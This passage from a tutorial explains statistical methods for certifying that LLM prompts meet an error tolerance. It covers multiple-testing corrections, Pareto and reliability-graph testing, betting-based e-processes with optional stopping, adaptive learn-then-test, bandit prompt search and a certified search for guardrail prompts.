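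To guard against a bad order, *Learn then Test* also describes starting at several places in the sequence and dividing $\delta$ among the starts. If the two weakest prompts came first, starting at the first and third places with 0.05 each would still certify the other three.

Holm and the fixed sequence are both special cases of sequential graphical testing. Each prompt begins with a share of $\delta$, and when a prompt passes, its share moves to other prompts along arrows that the user drew beforehand. A fixed sequence puts all of $\delta$ on the first prompt and moves it to the next one each time a prompt passes. Holm starts with equal shares and splits each freed share equally among the prompts that have not yet passed.

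**Benjamini–Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate (FDR), which is a weaker requirement. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\delta/N$, and certifies the $k$ prompts with the smallest p-values. The third p-value, 0.043, is below its threshold of 0.06, while the fourth and fifth exceed theirs, so three prompts pass. The thresholds are set this way because, out of $N$ prompts, at most about $Nt$ unreliable ones should get a p-value below $t$. Setting $t=k\delta/N$ gives at most about $k\delta$ unreliable prompts among the $k$ certified, a share of at most about $\delta$.

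The choice of p-value can matter as much as the choice of correction. The best prompt's p-value is 0.039 with Hoeffding and 0.0005 with Hoeffding–Bentkus. Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg all certify no prompts with Hoeffding's p-values, but Bonferroni certifies one with Hoeffding–Bentkus.

### When all prompts share the same messages

Bonferroni, Holm and fixed-sequence testing remain valid however the p-values depend on each other. The standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg holds if the p-values are independent, which would require separate messages for every prompt, or if they have a certain kind of positive dependence. This dependence is plausible for prompts that tend to fail on the same messages, but it is a stronger condition than positive correlation and difficult to check.

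Farzaneh and Simeone describe two alternatives that work under any dependence between the p-values. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure divides every Benjamini–Hochberg threshold by $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N$. For five prompts the divisor is 2.28, which lowers the third threshold to 0.026, and the procedure certifies only two prompts. For 100 prompts the divisor is 5.19, which makes the thresholds for the five smallest p-values stricter than Bonferroni's, so the procedure is only worth using if the shop expects to certify at least six prompts.

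The other alternative, e-BH, uses e-values instead of p-values. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th largest e-value is at least $N/(k\delta)$, then certifies the $k$ prompts with the largest e-values. It needs no divisor, but e-values tend to be weaker evidence than p-values when the number of executions is fixed. If the shop bets half the maximum stake on each message, the first two prompts end with about 304 and 5.3 units. The thresholds are 50 and 25, so e-BH certifies only the first prompt.

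Two other refinements, Hochberg's procedure and Šidák's correction, do not certify a third prompt here, and both require assumptions about dependence between the tests. Hochberg's procedure applies Holm's thresholds starting from the largest p-value. Šidák's correction raises the Bonferroni threshold slightly, from 0.02 to 0.0209.

The safe corrections ignore dependence, which is a drawback because prompts written by a model are often near-copies of each other. Bonferroni corrects for 100 tests even when a pool of 100 prompts behaves like three or four independent ones. The Westfall–Young method can exploit this overlap, but it has to reshuffle the data in a way that would not change the data's distribution if the hypotheses were true. Shuffling labels does this when testing whether two groups differ, but there is no obvious equivalent for testing whether an error rate exceeds 20%.

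### What a large pool costs

The next table shows how the Bonferroni correction's requirements grow with the number of prompts, for $\alpha=0.2$ and $\delta=0.1$. The fourth column gives the smallest sample size at which a prompt with a true error rate of 10% passes the exact test at least 80% of the time.

| Prompts in the pool | Threshold | Executions per prompt with no failures | Executions per prompt with a true error of 10% | Total for the pool |
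|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 11 | 63 | 63 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 21 | 134 | 1,340 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 31 | 207 | 20,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 42 | 280 | 280,000 |

With 100 prompts, even a prompt that never fails needs 31 executions to pass, or 3,100 across the pool. A prompt with a 10% error rate needs 207 executions (the normal approximation gives 222) and may fail up to 24 times. The number of executions it needs grows slowly, by about 70 each time the pool becomes ten times larger. The total grows quickly because every prompt, including those with no chance of passing, has to be tested against the stricter standard.

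Labels are a smaller problem because all the prompts can share them. At 30 cents per label and 0.3 cents per execution, the shop would pay about 62 euros for 207 labelled messages and another 62 for 20,700 executions. With 1,000 prompts, it would pay 84 euros for labels and 840 for executions.

If the budget is fixed, a larger pool weakens the test. With 6,300 executions for 100 prompts, each prompt gets 63. A prompt with a 10% error rate would pass 83% of the time if tested alone with 63 executions. When tested as one of 100, it is allowed only 3 failures and passes 11% of the time. Adding candidates therefore helps only if they are good enough to make up for the stricter threshold, and the shop can save many executions by first removing weak prompts using other data.

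### Pareto testing

Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) formalized this filtering in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*. They wanted to reduce the computation language models need by skipping some of the layers, attention heads or input text. Each kind of saving has its own threshold, so there are quickly too many combinations to test one by one.

Their method, Pareto testing, splits the labelled data in two. The first part serves to find promising candidates, and the second to test them:

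1. Measure every candidate on the first part, both on the losses that have a limit and on anything else the user wants to minimise, such as cost.
2. Keep the Pareto frontier, which consists of the candidates that no other candidate beats on all these measures.
3. Order the frontier by p-values from the first part, with the strongest evidence of reliability first.
4. Run a fixed-sequence test in that order on the second part.

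Suppose the shop wants a short prompt because it pays for every word the model reads. The five prompts above have 60, 40, 45, 25 and 30 words, and their failure counts now come from the first part of the data. The shop drops the 45-word prompt because the 40-word prompt is shorter and failed less often. It also drops the 30-word prompt, which is longer and failed more often than the 25-word one. It then tests the prompts with 60, 40 and 25 words, in that order, on 200 new messages.

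Because the ordering comes from separate data, it can't invalidate the guarantee. But if a prompt ranks first only by luck, it will probably fail on the second part of the data, and then the shop certifies no prompts.

For large pools, using part of the data to rank the prompts first can give a good prompt a better chance of passing and require fewer executions. Suppose the shop has 100 prompts and 400 labelled messages, and one of the prompts has a true error of 15%. If all 100 run on all 400 messages, Bonferroni allows 55 failures, and this prompt has a 27% chance of passing. If the shop uses 200 messages for ranking and this prompt comes first in the sequence, it can fail on up to 32 of the other 200 and has about a 70% chance of passing. The number of executions falls from 40,000 to 20,000 plus 200 for each prompt that reaches the test.

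That advantage shrinks for prompts later in the sequence, which are tested only if every earlier prompt passes. The sequence runs from the most accurate prompt to the least accurate, and on the frontier a less accurate prompt is always shorter. The shortest prompt, which the shop would most like to certify, therefore comes last. If the shop cared only about errors, the frontier would normally contain a single prompt, and Pareto testing would only check that prompt on fresh messages.

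### Reliability graphs

Testing in a single sequence stops at the first failure, even if later prompts are good. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Selection via Hypothesis Testing on Reliability Graphs* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2025) replaces the sequence with a branching graph, in a method called reliability graph-based Pareto testing (RG-PT). An arrow from one prompt to another means that the first is expected to be more reliable, for instance because it is longer and more detailed.

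RG-PT begins with the Pareto frontier from the first part of the data, as before. It then compares every pair of prompts on the frontier, combining their p-values with any prior opinion about which is better. (The printed formula gives better odds to the prompt with the larger p-value, and so weaker evidence, which is presumably a mistake.) The Bradley–Terry model turns these comparisons into a score for each prompt, and RG-PT groups prompts with similar scores into levels. Each prompt's parents are the prompts one level up whose losses best predict its own.

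On the second part of the data, an existing algorithm called DAGGER works through the graph from the top. It tests a prompt only if all its parents have passed, so a failure rules out every prompt below it, while testing continues on other branches. DAGGER sets each prompt's threshold based on its place in the graph and the number of prompts certified so far. This controls the FDR, and a version with stricter thresholds does so under any dependence between the p-values.

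Farzaneh and Simeone tried this on their pool of 100 film-review prompts, which Llama 3 70B had written by forward generation. The smaller Llama 3 8B judged the reviews. They used 1,000 reviews for ranking, 1,000 for testing and 1,000 for evaluating the result, with $\alpha=0.2$ and an FDR limit of 0.1. The prior information came from GPT-4 Turbo, which picked the prompt more likely to get a correct answer from each pair, and it had the same weight as the 1,000 ranking reviews. They repeated the experiment 100 times with different random splits, choosing the shortest certified prompt each time.

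On the reviews, RG-PT found shorter prompts than either learn-then-test with Benjamini–Hochberg or Pareto testing. It also did so on two other tasks, rating how similar two sentences are and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts. The paper plots the lengths for those two tasks on axes marked from about 35 to 50, so RG-PT's prompts were only modestly shorter in absolute terms. Its average FDR was 0.089 for the reviews, 0.095 for sentence similarity and 0.092 for word meanings, all within the limit.

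Two further experiments show how the graph affects the results. With a single level, RG-PT behaves like learn-then-test, and with 100 levels it behaves like Pareto testing. An intermediate number of levels produced the shortest prompts. When Farzaneh and Simeone reversed a growing share of GPT-4 Turbo's opinions, the certified prompts became longer but the FDR stayed below 0.1. Once more than 60% were reversed, RG-PT certified no prompts.

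The comparison would be more convincing with a better p-value. All three methods used Hoeffding's, although the grading was pass/fail, which allows an exact binomial test. Learn-then-test tested each prompt on all 2,000 examples. At the strictest Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for 100 prompts, a prompt's observed error could be at most 15.8% with Hoeffding's p-value, compared with 17.2% with the exact test. Shorter prompts tend to have higher error rates, so the exact test might have certified some that all three methods missed, and RG-PT's lead might have changed.

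### Choosing one prompt from the certified set

The shop needs only one prompt, and under FWER control it can pick any prompt from the certified set, whether the shortest, the fastest or the manager's favourite, without weakening the guarantee.

The best of the five prompts has an observed error of 11%, but the shop has certified only that its true error is at most the 20% tolerance. The shop can get a tighter bound of about 16%, which still allows for all five tests, by calculating the Clopper–Pearson bound with $\delta/5$ in place of $\delta$.

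If the shop deploys the certified prompt with the fewest failures, Bonferroni and Holm can stop it from deploying any prompt, but they never change which one it picks. The prompt with the fewest failures overall also has the smallest p-value, so it is certified whenever any prompt is. This makes one comparison by Farzaneh and Simeone hard to interpret. In their clothing-image experiment, the setting with the lowest observed error exceeded the tolerance in 53% of runs, against 3% for learn-then-test with Bonferroni. Both methods pick the same setting whenever Bonferroni certifies anything, so the difference should come from runs where it certified nothing. Yet in the one run they tabulate, four of the 12 settings pass easily, and both methods would choose the same one.

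FDR control gives no such freedom of choice. A version of fixed-sequence testing that controls the FDR, which Farzaneh and Simeone used for Pareto testing in the prompt experiment, makes the problem easy to see. In its simplest form it stops at the first failure and tests the $i$-th prompt in the sequence at level

$$\delta_i=\frac{N\delta}{N-i+1}.$$

For five prompts and $\delta=0.1$, the levels are 0.1, 0.125, 0.167, 0.25 and 0.5. Taken in the order of the table, all five pass, including the one with 38 failures and a p-value of 0.40.

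The guarantee is still correct. Suppose the first four prompts are reliable and nearly always pass, and the fifth has a true error rate just over 20%. The fifth passes if it has at most 39 failures in 200, which happens 47% of the time. One in five certified prompts is then unreliable, so the FDR is about 0.47 × 1/5, or 9%. But if the fifth prompt is the shortest and the shop always deploys the shortest certified prompt, it deploys an unreliable prompt in 47% of repetitions.

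The RG-PT experiment has the same gap. If each certified set had ten prompts and at most one was bad, an average FDR of 0.089 would mean that 89% of the sets contained a bad prompt. That prompt may well be the shortest in its set, since the reliability graph is based on the expectation that shorter prompts are less reliable.

In the tutorial *From Tuning to Guarantees*, Farzaneh (2025) links the false discovery rate (FDR) to cases where the average purity of a whole set matters. By that standard, the prompt experiment needed family-wise error rate (FWER) control.

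A shop that has already used an FDR procedure can still check its choice on new data. It runs the shortest certified prompt on fresh messages and applies the exact single-prompt test at level $\delta$. If the prompt fails, the shop can't simply test the next-shortest prompt on the same messages, because trying prompts until one passes brings back the multiple-testing problem.

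## Spending executions adaptively and stopping early

Checking one prompt repeatedly causes the same problem as trying many prompts. Each check or new prompt is another chance for a lucky result, and one lucky result is enough for a prompt to be accepted.

Suppose the shop tests a prompt at $\alpha=0.2$ and $\delta=0.1$ without fixing the number of messages. It calculates the exact binomial p-value after every run and approves the prompt as soon as $p\le0.1$. That can happen after 11 runs with no failures, 18 with one, 25 with two, and so on. If the prompt's true error is just above 20%, its chance of meeting any particular one of these conditions is below 10%, but its chance of having met at least one is 17% by the 25th run and 25% by the 63rd. A single check after 63 runs would wrongly approve it 9% of the time.

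Statisticians use the term optional stopping when a tester keeps testing after each failed check and stops at the first pass. Farzaneh and Simeone point out that the chance of a wrong approval approaches 100% if the tester keeps going for long enough. The approved prompt's observed error also underestimates its true error on average, because the tester stopped when the prompt looked good.

### Early exits that need no new theory

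A fixed test can end early if the remaining runs can't change its result. With 63 messages and 8 failures allowed, the shop can reject a prompt at its ninth failure. It can also approve a prompt that has passed its first 55 runs, because the limit allows all 8 remaining runs to fail. Stopping at either point gives the same decision as completing all 63 runs, so the test's guarantee still holds.

Stopping early saves many runs on bad prompts. Testing 100 prompts with the Bonferroni correction took 207 runs per prompt, with 24 failures allowed. A prompt with a 25% error rate reaches its 25th failure after about 100 runs, so testing 100 such prompts would take about 10,000 runs instead of 20,700. Stopping early saves far fewer runs on good prompts. A prompt that never fails still needs 183 runs, although a test designed to allow no failures would have needed only 31.

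### Evidence that survives optional stopping

The betting test for graded losses, which the shop used with a fixed number of runs, also works when the shop decides as it goes along. If the shop starts with $E_0=1$ unit of money, then after $t$ runs with losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_t$ it has

$$E_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\mu_i(\alpha-\ell_i)\bigr),\qquad 0<\mu_i<\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

The stake $\mu_i$ may depend on earlier results, but the shop has to set it before seeing $\ell_i$. With $\alpha=0.2$ and a constant stake of $\mu=0.5$, each success multiplies the money by 1.1 and each failure by 0.6, so one failure cancels the gains from five or six successes. The shop approves the prompt once its money reaches $1/\delta=10$ units. That takes 25 runs with no failures, because $1.1^{24}$ is 9.8 and $1.1^{25}$ is 10.8. It takes 31 runs with one failure and 37 with two.

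To see why the shop can check after every run, suppose the prompt is unreliable, so that $R>\alpha$. Whatever has happened so far, the next multiplier averages $1+\mu(\alpha-R)$, which is less than 1. Now let the shop put its money away as soon as it reaches $1/\delta$, and write $W_t$ for what it has after $t$ runs under this rule. Before that moment the expected amount can't rise, and afterwards the amount stays the same, so $\mathbb{E}[W_t]\le1$ for every $t$. By Markov's inequality, $W_t$ is at least $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. But $W_t\ge1/\delta$ exactly when the money reached $1/\delta$ at some point in the first $t$ runs, so

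$$\mathbb{P}\left(\max_{s\le t}E_s\ge\frac1\delta\right)\le\delta .$$

This result, Ville's inequality, holds for every $t$, so it covers every point at which the shop might stop. The shop can therefore stop for any reason, such as good results, an exhausted budget, or a deadline. An approval also stands if later failures bring the money back down.

The sequence $E_t$ is called an e-process because its value is a valid e-value whenever the tester stops. The reciprocal of its highest value so far, $P_t=1/\max_{s\le t}E_s$, is a p-value that stays valid however often the tester checks it. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same property to stop testing a model once the estimate of its error is precise enough, and *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses it to rank models.

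The proof holds only if each message is a fresh random draw. If the shop's file lists all the billing messages first, 25 runs without an error may show only that the prompt works on billing messages. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that the evaluation framework Inspect does not shuffle samples by default.

*Knowing When to Stop* recommends a Bayesian approach, which starts from a prior, a distribution of how likely each error rate is before testing, and updates it after each run. The stopping rule doesn't affect the updated distribution, which depends only on the data and the prior, but it does affect how often a bad prompt gets approved. Suppose the shop considers all error rates from 0 to 100% equally likely and stops once it is 90% sure that the rate is at most 20%. This is almost the same rule as checking the p-value after every run, except that it stops one run sooner. It wrongly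 approves a prompt with an error rate just above 20% 29% of the time within 63 runs. The 90% is correct on average over prompts whose error rates really are spread evenly, but prompts from an optimizer may well cluster near the limit.

### How much to bet

The size of the stake doesn't affect the guarantee, but it has a large effect on how long the test takes. With pass/fail grading, the logarithm of the money grows on average by

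$$g(\mu)=(1-R)\ln(1+\mu\alpha)+R\ln\bigl(1-\mu(1-\alpha)\bigr)$$

per run, so the test takes about $\ln(1/\delta)/g(\mu)$ runs. The stake that maximises $g$ is

$$\mu^*=\frac{\alpha-R}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

The table gives the approximate number of runs for $\alpha=0.2$ and $\delta=0.1$. "Loses" means that the money tends to shrink even though the prompt is reliable.

| True error | Runs at μ = 0.125 | Runs at μ = 0.5 | Runs at μ = 1 | Best stake | Runs at the best stake |
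|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 26 | 14 | 1.19 | 13 |
| 5% | 127 | 35 | 25 | 0.94 | 25 |
| 10% | 197 | 66 | 732 | 0.63 | 63 |
| 15% | 444 | 525 | loses | 0.31 | 275 |
| 18% | 1,795 | loses | loses | 0.125 | 1,795 |

High stakes work well only for prompts that rarely fail. At $\mu=0.5$, the e-process tends to shrink for any prompt with an error rate above 15.7%, so the test will probably never approve the prompt with an 18% error rate. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that a valid e-process can have no power.

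For the 18% prompt, the best stake multiplies the money by 1.025 after a success and by 0.9 after a failure. These nearly cancel out, leaving an average growth of 0.13% per run, so reaching 10 units takes about 1,800 runs. The fixed exact test needed 1,750 for an 80% chance of approval. The two methods also need about the same number of runs in the other rows, which suggests that the test takes many runs because the margin is narrow, and that stopping early can't reduce the number much.

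The shop doesn't know the true error, so it can't calculate the best stake in advance. Farzaneh and Simeone describe two strategies that learn the stake as results come in. aGRAPA estimates the error from the runs so far and bets accordingly. The online Newton step adjusts the stake after each result in the direction that would have made more money. When Zecchin and colleagues tested betting strategies on robot control, all the ones that learned the stake did about equally well. A constant stake of 1 did worst, and the maximum stake did surprisingly well. That test used graded rewards, which rarely take the extreme value that would wipe out the money. The maximum stake is much riskier with pass/fail grading.

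### Adaptive learn-then-test

With one prompt, the only choice is when to stop. With a pool, the shop can also choose which prompt to run next. Adaptive learn-then-test (aLTT), which Zecchin and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, keeps a separate e-process for every prompt and repeats four steps:

1. **Choose a prompt.** With probability $1-\varepsilon$, take the prompt with the most money among those not yet certified. Otherwise pick one of the uncertified prompts at random. This is called an ε-greedy rule.
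2. **Run it and update.** Grade the output and multiply that prompt's money by $1+\mu(\alpha-\ell)$. The other prompts' money stays the same.
3. **Certify.** Apply a correction for multiple testing to the whole pool and see which prompts pass.
4. **Stop or continue.** Stop when $d$ prompts have passed, where $d$ is a number the user chose beforehand, or when the budget runs out.

Suppose the shop tests five prompts with $\mu=0.5$ and wants one that passes. To keep the family-wise error rate (FWER) at 10%, it can use the Bonferroni correction, which raises the requirement from 10 units to 50. After ten runs each, the prompts have failed 0, 1, 1, 2 and 4 times and have 2.59, 1.41, 1.41, 0.77 and 0.23 units. Under the greedy rule, the shop next runs the first prompt, which would pass after 32 more runs without a failure. If that prompt instead fails its next two runs, it drops to 0.93 units,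 and the shop switches to one of the prompts with 1.41.

Without the random choices, a good prompt that happened to fail its first run might never get another. The choice of $\varepsilon$, or of any other rule for picking the next prompt, affects only how quickly the shop finds reliable prompts. Ville's inequality holds for each prompt under any rule, so even a poor rule can't make the certificates less trustworthy.

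For control of the false discovery rate (FDR), aLTT uses e-Benjamini–Hochberg (e-BH), which certifies $k$ prompts if each has at least $N/(k\delta)$ units. In a pool of 100 prompts with $\delta=0.1$, a single prompt needs 1,000 units to pass, as with Bonferroni, but ten prompts can pass together with 100 units each. The proof is short and doesn't depend on how the prompts' results are related. If a certified set $\hat\Lambda$ contains $k$ prompts, each member has $E_i\ge N/(k\delta)$, so $1/k\le\delta E_i/N$. Adding this up over the unreliable prompts $U$ gives

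$$\mathrm{FDR}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i\in U\cap\hat\Lambda}\frac{1}{|\hat\Lambda|}\right]\le\sum_{i\in U}\frac{\delta}{N}\,\mathbb{E}[E_i]\le\frac{|U|}{N}\,\delta\le\delta .$$

### Sharing labelled messages

Adaptive testing saves executions, but the shop spends more on labels. Zecchin and colleagues let all the prompts in one round share a message, but they assume new data for each round. If the shop tests only one prompt per round, every execution needs a new label. At 30 cents per label and 0.3 cents per execution, 2,000 such rounds would cost 600 euros for labels and 6 euros for executions.

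Running every prompt on the same list of messages in the same order would use fewer resources, but it would also make a prompt's next result partly predictable from the other prompts' results. If three prompts have already passed on the next message, the fourth will probably pass too.

FWER control remains valid despite the hints, as long as each prompt's stake depends only on its own earlier results. Ville's inequality bounds the probability that an unreliable prompt's money ever reaches a given level, so the guarantee holds however the shop decides when to stop. The proof for e-BH may not hold because it uses the money at the moment of stopping, and the shop could use the hints to stop just before a hard message. FWER control is therefore the better choice for a shop that wants to share messages across rounds.

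### The prompt experiment

Zecchin and colleagues tested aLTT on ten of the language tasks from Honovich and colleagues, including forming plurals, finding rhymes, adding numbers and translating from English to Spanish. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the candidate prompts by forward generation, and Llama 3 8B carried them out. Grading was pass/fail, with $\alpha=0.2$ and $\delta=0.1$. All methods used the online Newton step to set their stakes.

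The experiment compared aLTT at several values of $\varepsilon$ with a non-adaptive version that picked every prompt at random. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, aLTT found half of the reliable prompts within 1,000 rounds, while the non-adaptive version had found less than 10%. Ordinary learn-then-test (LTT), which gives no results until the end, finished with less than half of aLTT's true positive rate.

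These figures are averages over tasks where testing ended with at least one certified prompt. A user can't know in advance whether a new task will be one of them, so the average is too optimistic as a forecast. Results also vary widely by task, and for English to Spanish the plotted rate appears to be zero for every method. The paper doesn't give the number of candidates per task. A thousand rounds would average 50 runs per prompt for 20 prompts but only 10 for 100, so readers can't easily tell how much testing their own pool would need.

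The comparison with LTT is less informative than the one with random choice. In the robot experiment, Zecchin and colleagues calculated LTT's p-values from e-processes, and in the prompt experiment they used the same bets for LTT as for aLTT. This isolates the effect of choosing prompts adaptively, but it puts LTT at a disadvantage because LTT has a fixed number of runs and so could use the stronger exact test.

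Suppose the shop runs 20 prompts on 100 messages each and applies the Bonferroni correction. The exact test allows 9 failures. A bettor with $\mu=0.5$ ends with enough money only if there are 6 or fewer failures. Even the best constant stake, picked with hindsight, allows at most 8. A prompt with a 10% error rate has 9 or fewer failures in 45% of such tests, but 6 or fewer in only 12%. An exact test might have narrowed aLTT's lead considerably, though it couldn't have given LTT any results before the last round.

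Zecchin and colleagues also measured the length of the shortest certified prompt after 2,000 rounds, for required accuracies from about 40% to 80%. aLTT found the shortest prompts at every required accuracy. With all methods, prompts got longer as the requirement rose, because fewer short ones qualified. The paper reports the lengths only as curves, on axes from 30 to 50, so the differences are at most moderate.

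Part of the difference in length comes from tasks where a method certified no prompts. For those tasks, Zecchin and colleagues entered the length of the longest candidate in the pool, and LTT returned empty sets for many tasks. LTT's curve therefore combines tasks where it selected long prompts with tasks where it selected none. The penalty is reasonable for comparing methods, since an empty set is a bad result for the user, but the curves don't show how much shorter aLTT's prompts were when both methods found some. The paper reports lengths under both FWER and FDR control, but only FWER control gives a guarantee for the one prompt that the user deploys.

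### Results outside language models

The robot experiment used 5,000 rounds to look for reliable controllers for a simulated running robot among 20 candidates. Lowering $\varepsilon$ raised the true positive rate from 0.32 to 0.85 under FWER control and from 0.40 to 0.85 under FDR control. Zecchin and colleagues also varied $\delta$ and measured how often aLTT certified a bad controller. Both error rates stayed below the limit throughout.

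Farzaneh and Simeone repeated the comparison with 20 settings of a wireless base station, averaging over 200 runs. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, aLTT reached half of LTT's final true positive rate after about 150 rounds under FDR control and 335 under FWER control, while LTT needed all 2,000. This comparison exaggerates the gain, since LTT by design certifies nothing before the last round. But with lower values of $\varepsilon$, aLTT also found more of the reliable settings than LTT by the end of the last round.

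In these experiments the greediest version, $\varepsilon=0.25$, always did best, and neither study tried a lower value. The best setting may be greedier still.

### Finding the best prompt on a budget

Another line of research also spends executions adaptively, but its goal is to find the best prompt. It treats each prompt as an "arm", a slot machine with unknown odds. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023) presents an early prompt optimizer that uses this idea. One of the selection rules it describes, successive rejects, runs the candidates in phases and drops the lowest scorer after each.

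Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, developed the idea into a set of methods called TRIPLE. The simplest is sequential halving, which splits the budget into equal phases, tests the remaining prompts equally in each phase, and then drops the worse half. With 100 prompts and 6,300 executions, there are seven phases of 900 executions:

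| Phase | Prompts left | New runs per prompt | Total runs per surviving prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 50 | 18 | 27 |
| 3 | 25 | 36 | 63 |
| 4 | 13 | 69 | 132 |
| 5 | 7 | 128 | 260 |
| 6 | 4 | 225 | 485 |
| 7 | 2 | 450 | 935 |

An equal split would give every prompt 63 runs. Halving gives the weakest prompts 9 runs each and the last two 935 each, so it can distinguish between prompts that perform similarly. The main risk is that a good prompt could be eliminated in the first phase, after only 9 runs.

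On GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, Shi and colleagues' basic methods improved performance by an average of 3% to 16% over earlier ways of choosing prompts. For large pools, they added versions that use the similarity between prompts, so testing one prompt also gives information about similar ones. These versions improved performance by 10% to 56% over comparable baselines. Both models are several generations old, but the argument for dropping weak prompts early doesn't depend on the model.

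These methods don't establish that the winner is reliable. If all 100 prompts have a 25% error rate, sequential halving still returns one of them. The theoretical guarantees for these methods concern how close the winner is to the best prompt in the pool. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes methods that look for the best arm within a fixed budget, methods that keep testing until they reach a given confidence of having the best arm, and methods that accept an arm within a small distance of the best. Even if we were certain of having the best prompt, its error could still exceed $\alpha$. Farzaneh and Simeone make the same point about successive halving and Hyperband, two similar methods popular for tuning machine learning systems.

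*Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the shop's problem by adding a threshold. Its method looks for the prompt that scores best on one measure among those that reach a required level on another. After each phase, it ranks the prompts that appear to meet the requirement above those that don't, and drops the lowest.

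They tested this on news summarisation, scoring prompts by ROUGE and requiring a minimum level of brevity. The pool had up to 100 prompts, and the budget averaged 3 to 10 runs per prompt. In the two settings with the largest gains, the method reached more than 80% and 90% of the score of the best prompt that met the requirement, compared with 20% to 50% when every prompt got the same number of runs. The evaluation was lenient, since a prompt counted as acceptable if it reached 90% of the required brevity.

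Li and colleagues assume that at least one prompt in the pool meets the requirement, so their method always returns a prompt, even if none is good enough. They prove that the chance of returning the wrong prompt falls exponentially with the budget, at a rate that depends on how far the prompts' true scores are from each other and from the threshold. This shows that the method is efficient, but the shop doesn't know these distances, so it can't use the result to calculate a $\delta$ for its own pool.

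### Combining the search with a certificate

The shop can search with sequential halving, then certify the winner by applying the exact test to it on fresh messages. With 63 messages, a winner with a 10% error rate has an 83% chance of passing. But if it fails, the shop can't test the runner-up on the same messages.

The shop can also search and certify at the same time, because aLTT's guarantee holds for any rule for choosing the next prompt, including sequential halving. The shop updates each prompt's money during the search and certifies any prompt that reaches 1,000 units, the Bonferroni requirement for 100 prompts. A prompt with a 10% error rate reaches 1,000 units in about 190 runs at the best stake, and every prompt that reaches the fifth phase gets 260 runs. When the same 6,300 executions were split equally, such a prompt had only an 11% chance of passing the exact test.

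This takes up to 935 labelled messages, which cost about 280 euros, even if all the prompts share them. A shop with only a few hundred labels would do better to stop the search sooner and keep the last 63 for a separate test. Zecchin and colleagues' experiments don't include a best-arm method followed by such a test, so they don't show whether aLTT would beat that combination when the user needs only one prompt.

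## Writing new prompts after testing has begun

A prompt written by studying an earlier prompt's failures can't be fairly tested on the same messages, because it depends on them. For example, after its best prompt fails the test, the shop might see that it filed several refund requests under "delivery", add a sentence about refunds, and run the new prompt on the same 200 messages. In the extreme case, a prompt that listed all 200 messages with their categories would score perfectly but might not help with next week's messages.

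People often do this by hand without noticing. For *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*, Silver (2026) reworded a prompt for a planning problem until it solved eight of ten tasks, then reworded it to perform worse until it solved only three. Both versions look like ordinary prompts, so someone who saw only one of them couldn't tell how much it had been reworded.

### Why the fixed-pool correction fails

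Using earlier scores to write new prompts can make the test unreliable, even if nobody looks at the messages. Suppose half of the shop's traffic never causes an error. The other half consists of 50 kinds of message, each making up 1% of the traffic. For each kind, "delivery" and "returns" are right equally often, and the wording doesn't show which is right. Any prompt gets half of these messages wrong, so every prompt has a true error rate of 25%, above the 20% limit.

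The shop tests one prompt on 200 labelled messages, then tests 50 variants, each of which changes the answer for one kind of message. It then writes a 52nd prompt combining all the changes that raised the score. This prompt fails on only about 24 of the 200 messages, or 12%, because its answers match chance patterns in this sample's labels. At $\delta=0.1$, with the Bonferroni correction for 52 prompts, the exact test allows at most 23 failures, so the prompt passes nearly half the time. If the shop had fixed all 52 prompts beforehand, the chance of any of them passing would have been below 0.1%.

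The Bonferroni proof adds up the chances of a wrong approval over the unreliable prompts in the pool, so the pool must not depend on the data. In the example, the data determined which of $2^{50}$ possible combinations became the last prompt. Correcting for all of them would restore the guarantee, but the test would then allow only 2 failures in 200.

### New prompts on new messages

Adaptive learn-then-test doesn't have this problem. As Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, it tests a fixed set of prompts on new data as they arrive, whereas a search with feedback keeps producing new prompts and testing them on the same data.

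The shop can add prompts during testing if it tests each one only on messages drawn after the prompt was written. It also has to divide $\delta$ among an unknown number of prompts, for example by giving the $j$-th prompt a level of $6\delta/(\pi^2j^2)$. These levels never total more than $\delta$, however many prompts the shop adds. With $\delta=0.1$, the tenth prompt gets a level of 0.0006. If its true error is 10%, it needs about 220 new messages for an 80% chance of passing, and labeling them costs about 66 euros.

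Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, note that if the data is split so that every round uses a new piece, the sample has to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Older methods that add random noise to each reported score need a sample that grows only with the square root of that number, but their proven bounds beat splitting only when both the dataset and the number of rounds are large.

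### Certified Prompt Search

It is cheaper to finish all the writing before the testing starts. Jawad and colleagues did this for guardrails, which are models that screen a request or a reply and answer BLOCK or ALLOW. A guardrail can miss something harmful or block something harmless. They put a limit $\alpha$ on the share of harmful examples that the guardrail misses and, within that limit, wanted it to let through as many harmless ones as possible. Their method, Certified Prompt Search (CPS), has four steps:

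1. Draw 20 random samples from the training data, with replacement, and run GEPA on each. This gives a pool of 20 prompts.
2. Run every prompt on the harmful examples in a separate certification set and calculate its Clopper–Pearson upper bound at level $\delta/20$.
3. Keep the prompts whose bound is at most $\alpha$.
4. Return the one that passes the most harmless examples in the certification set, or none if no prompt qualifies.

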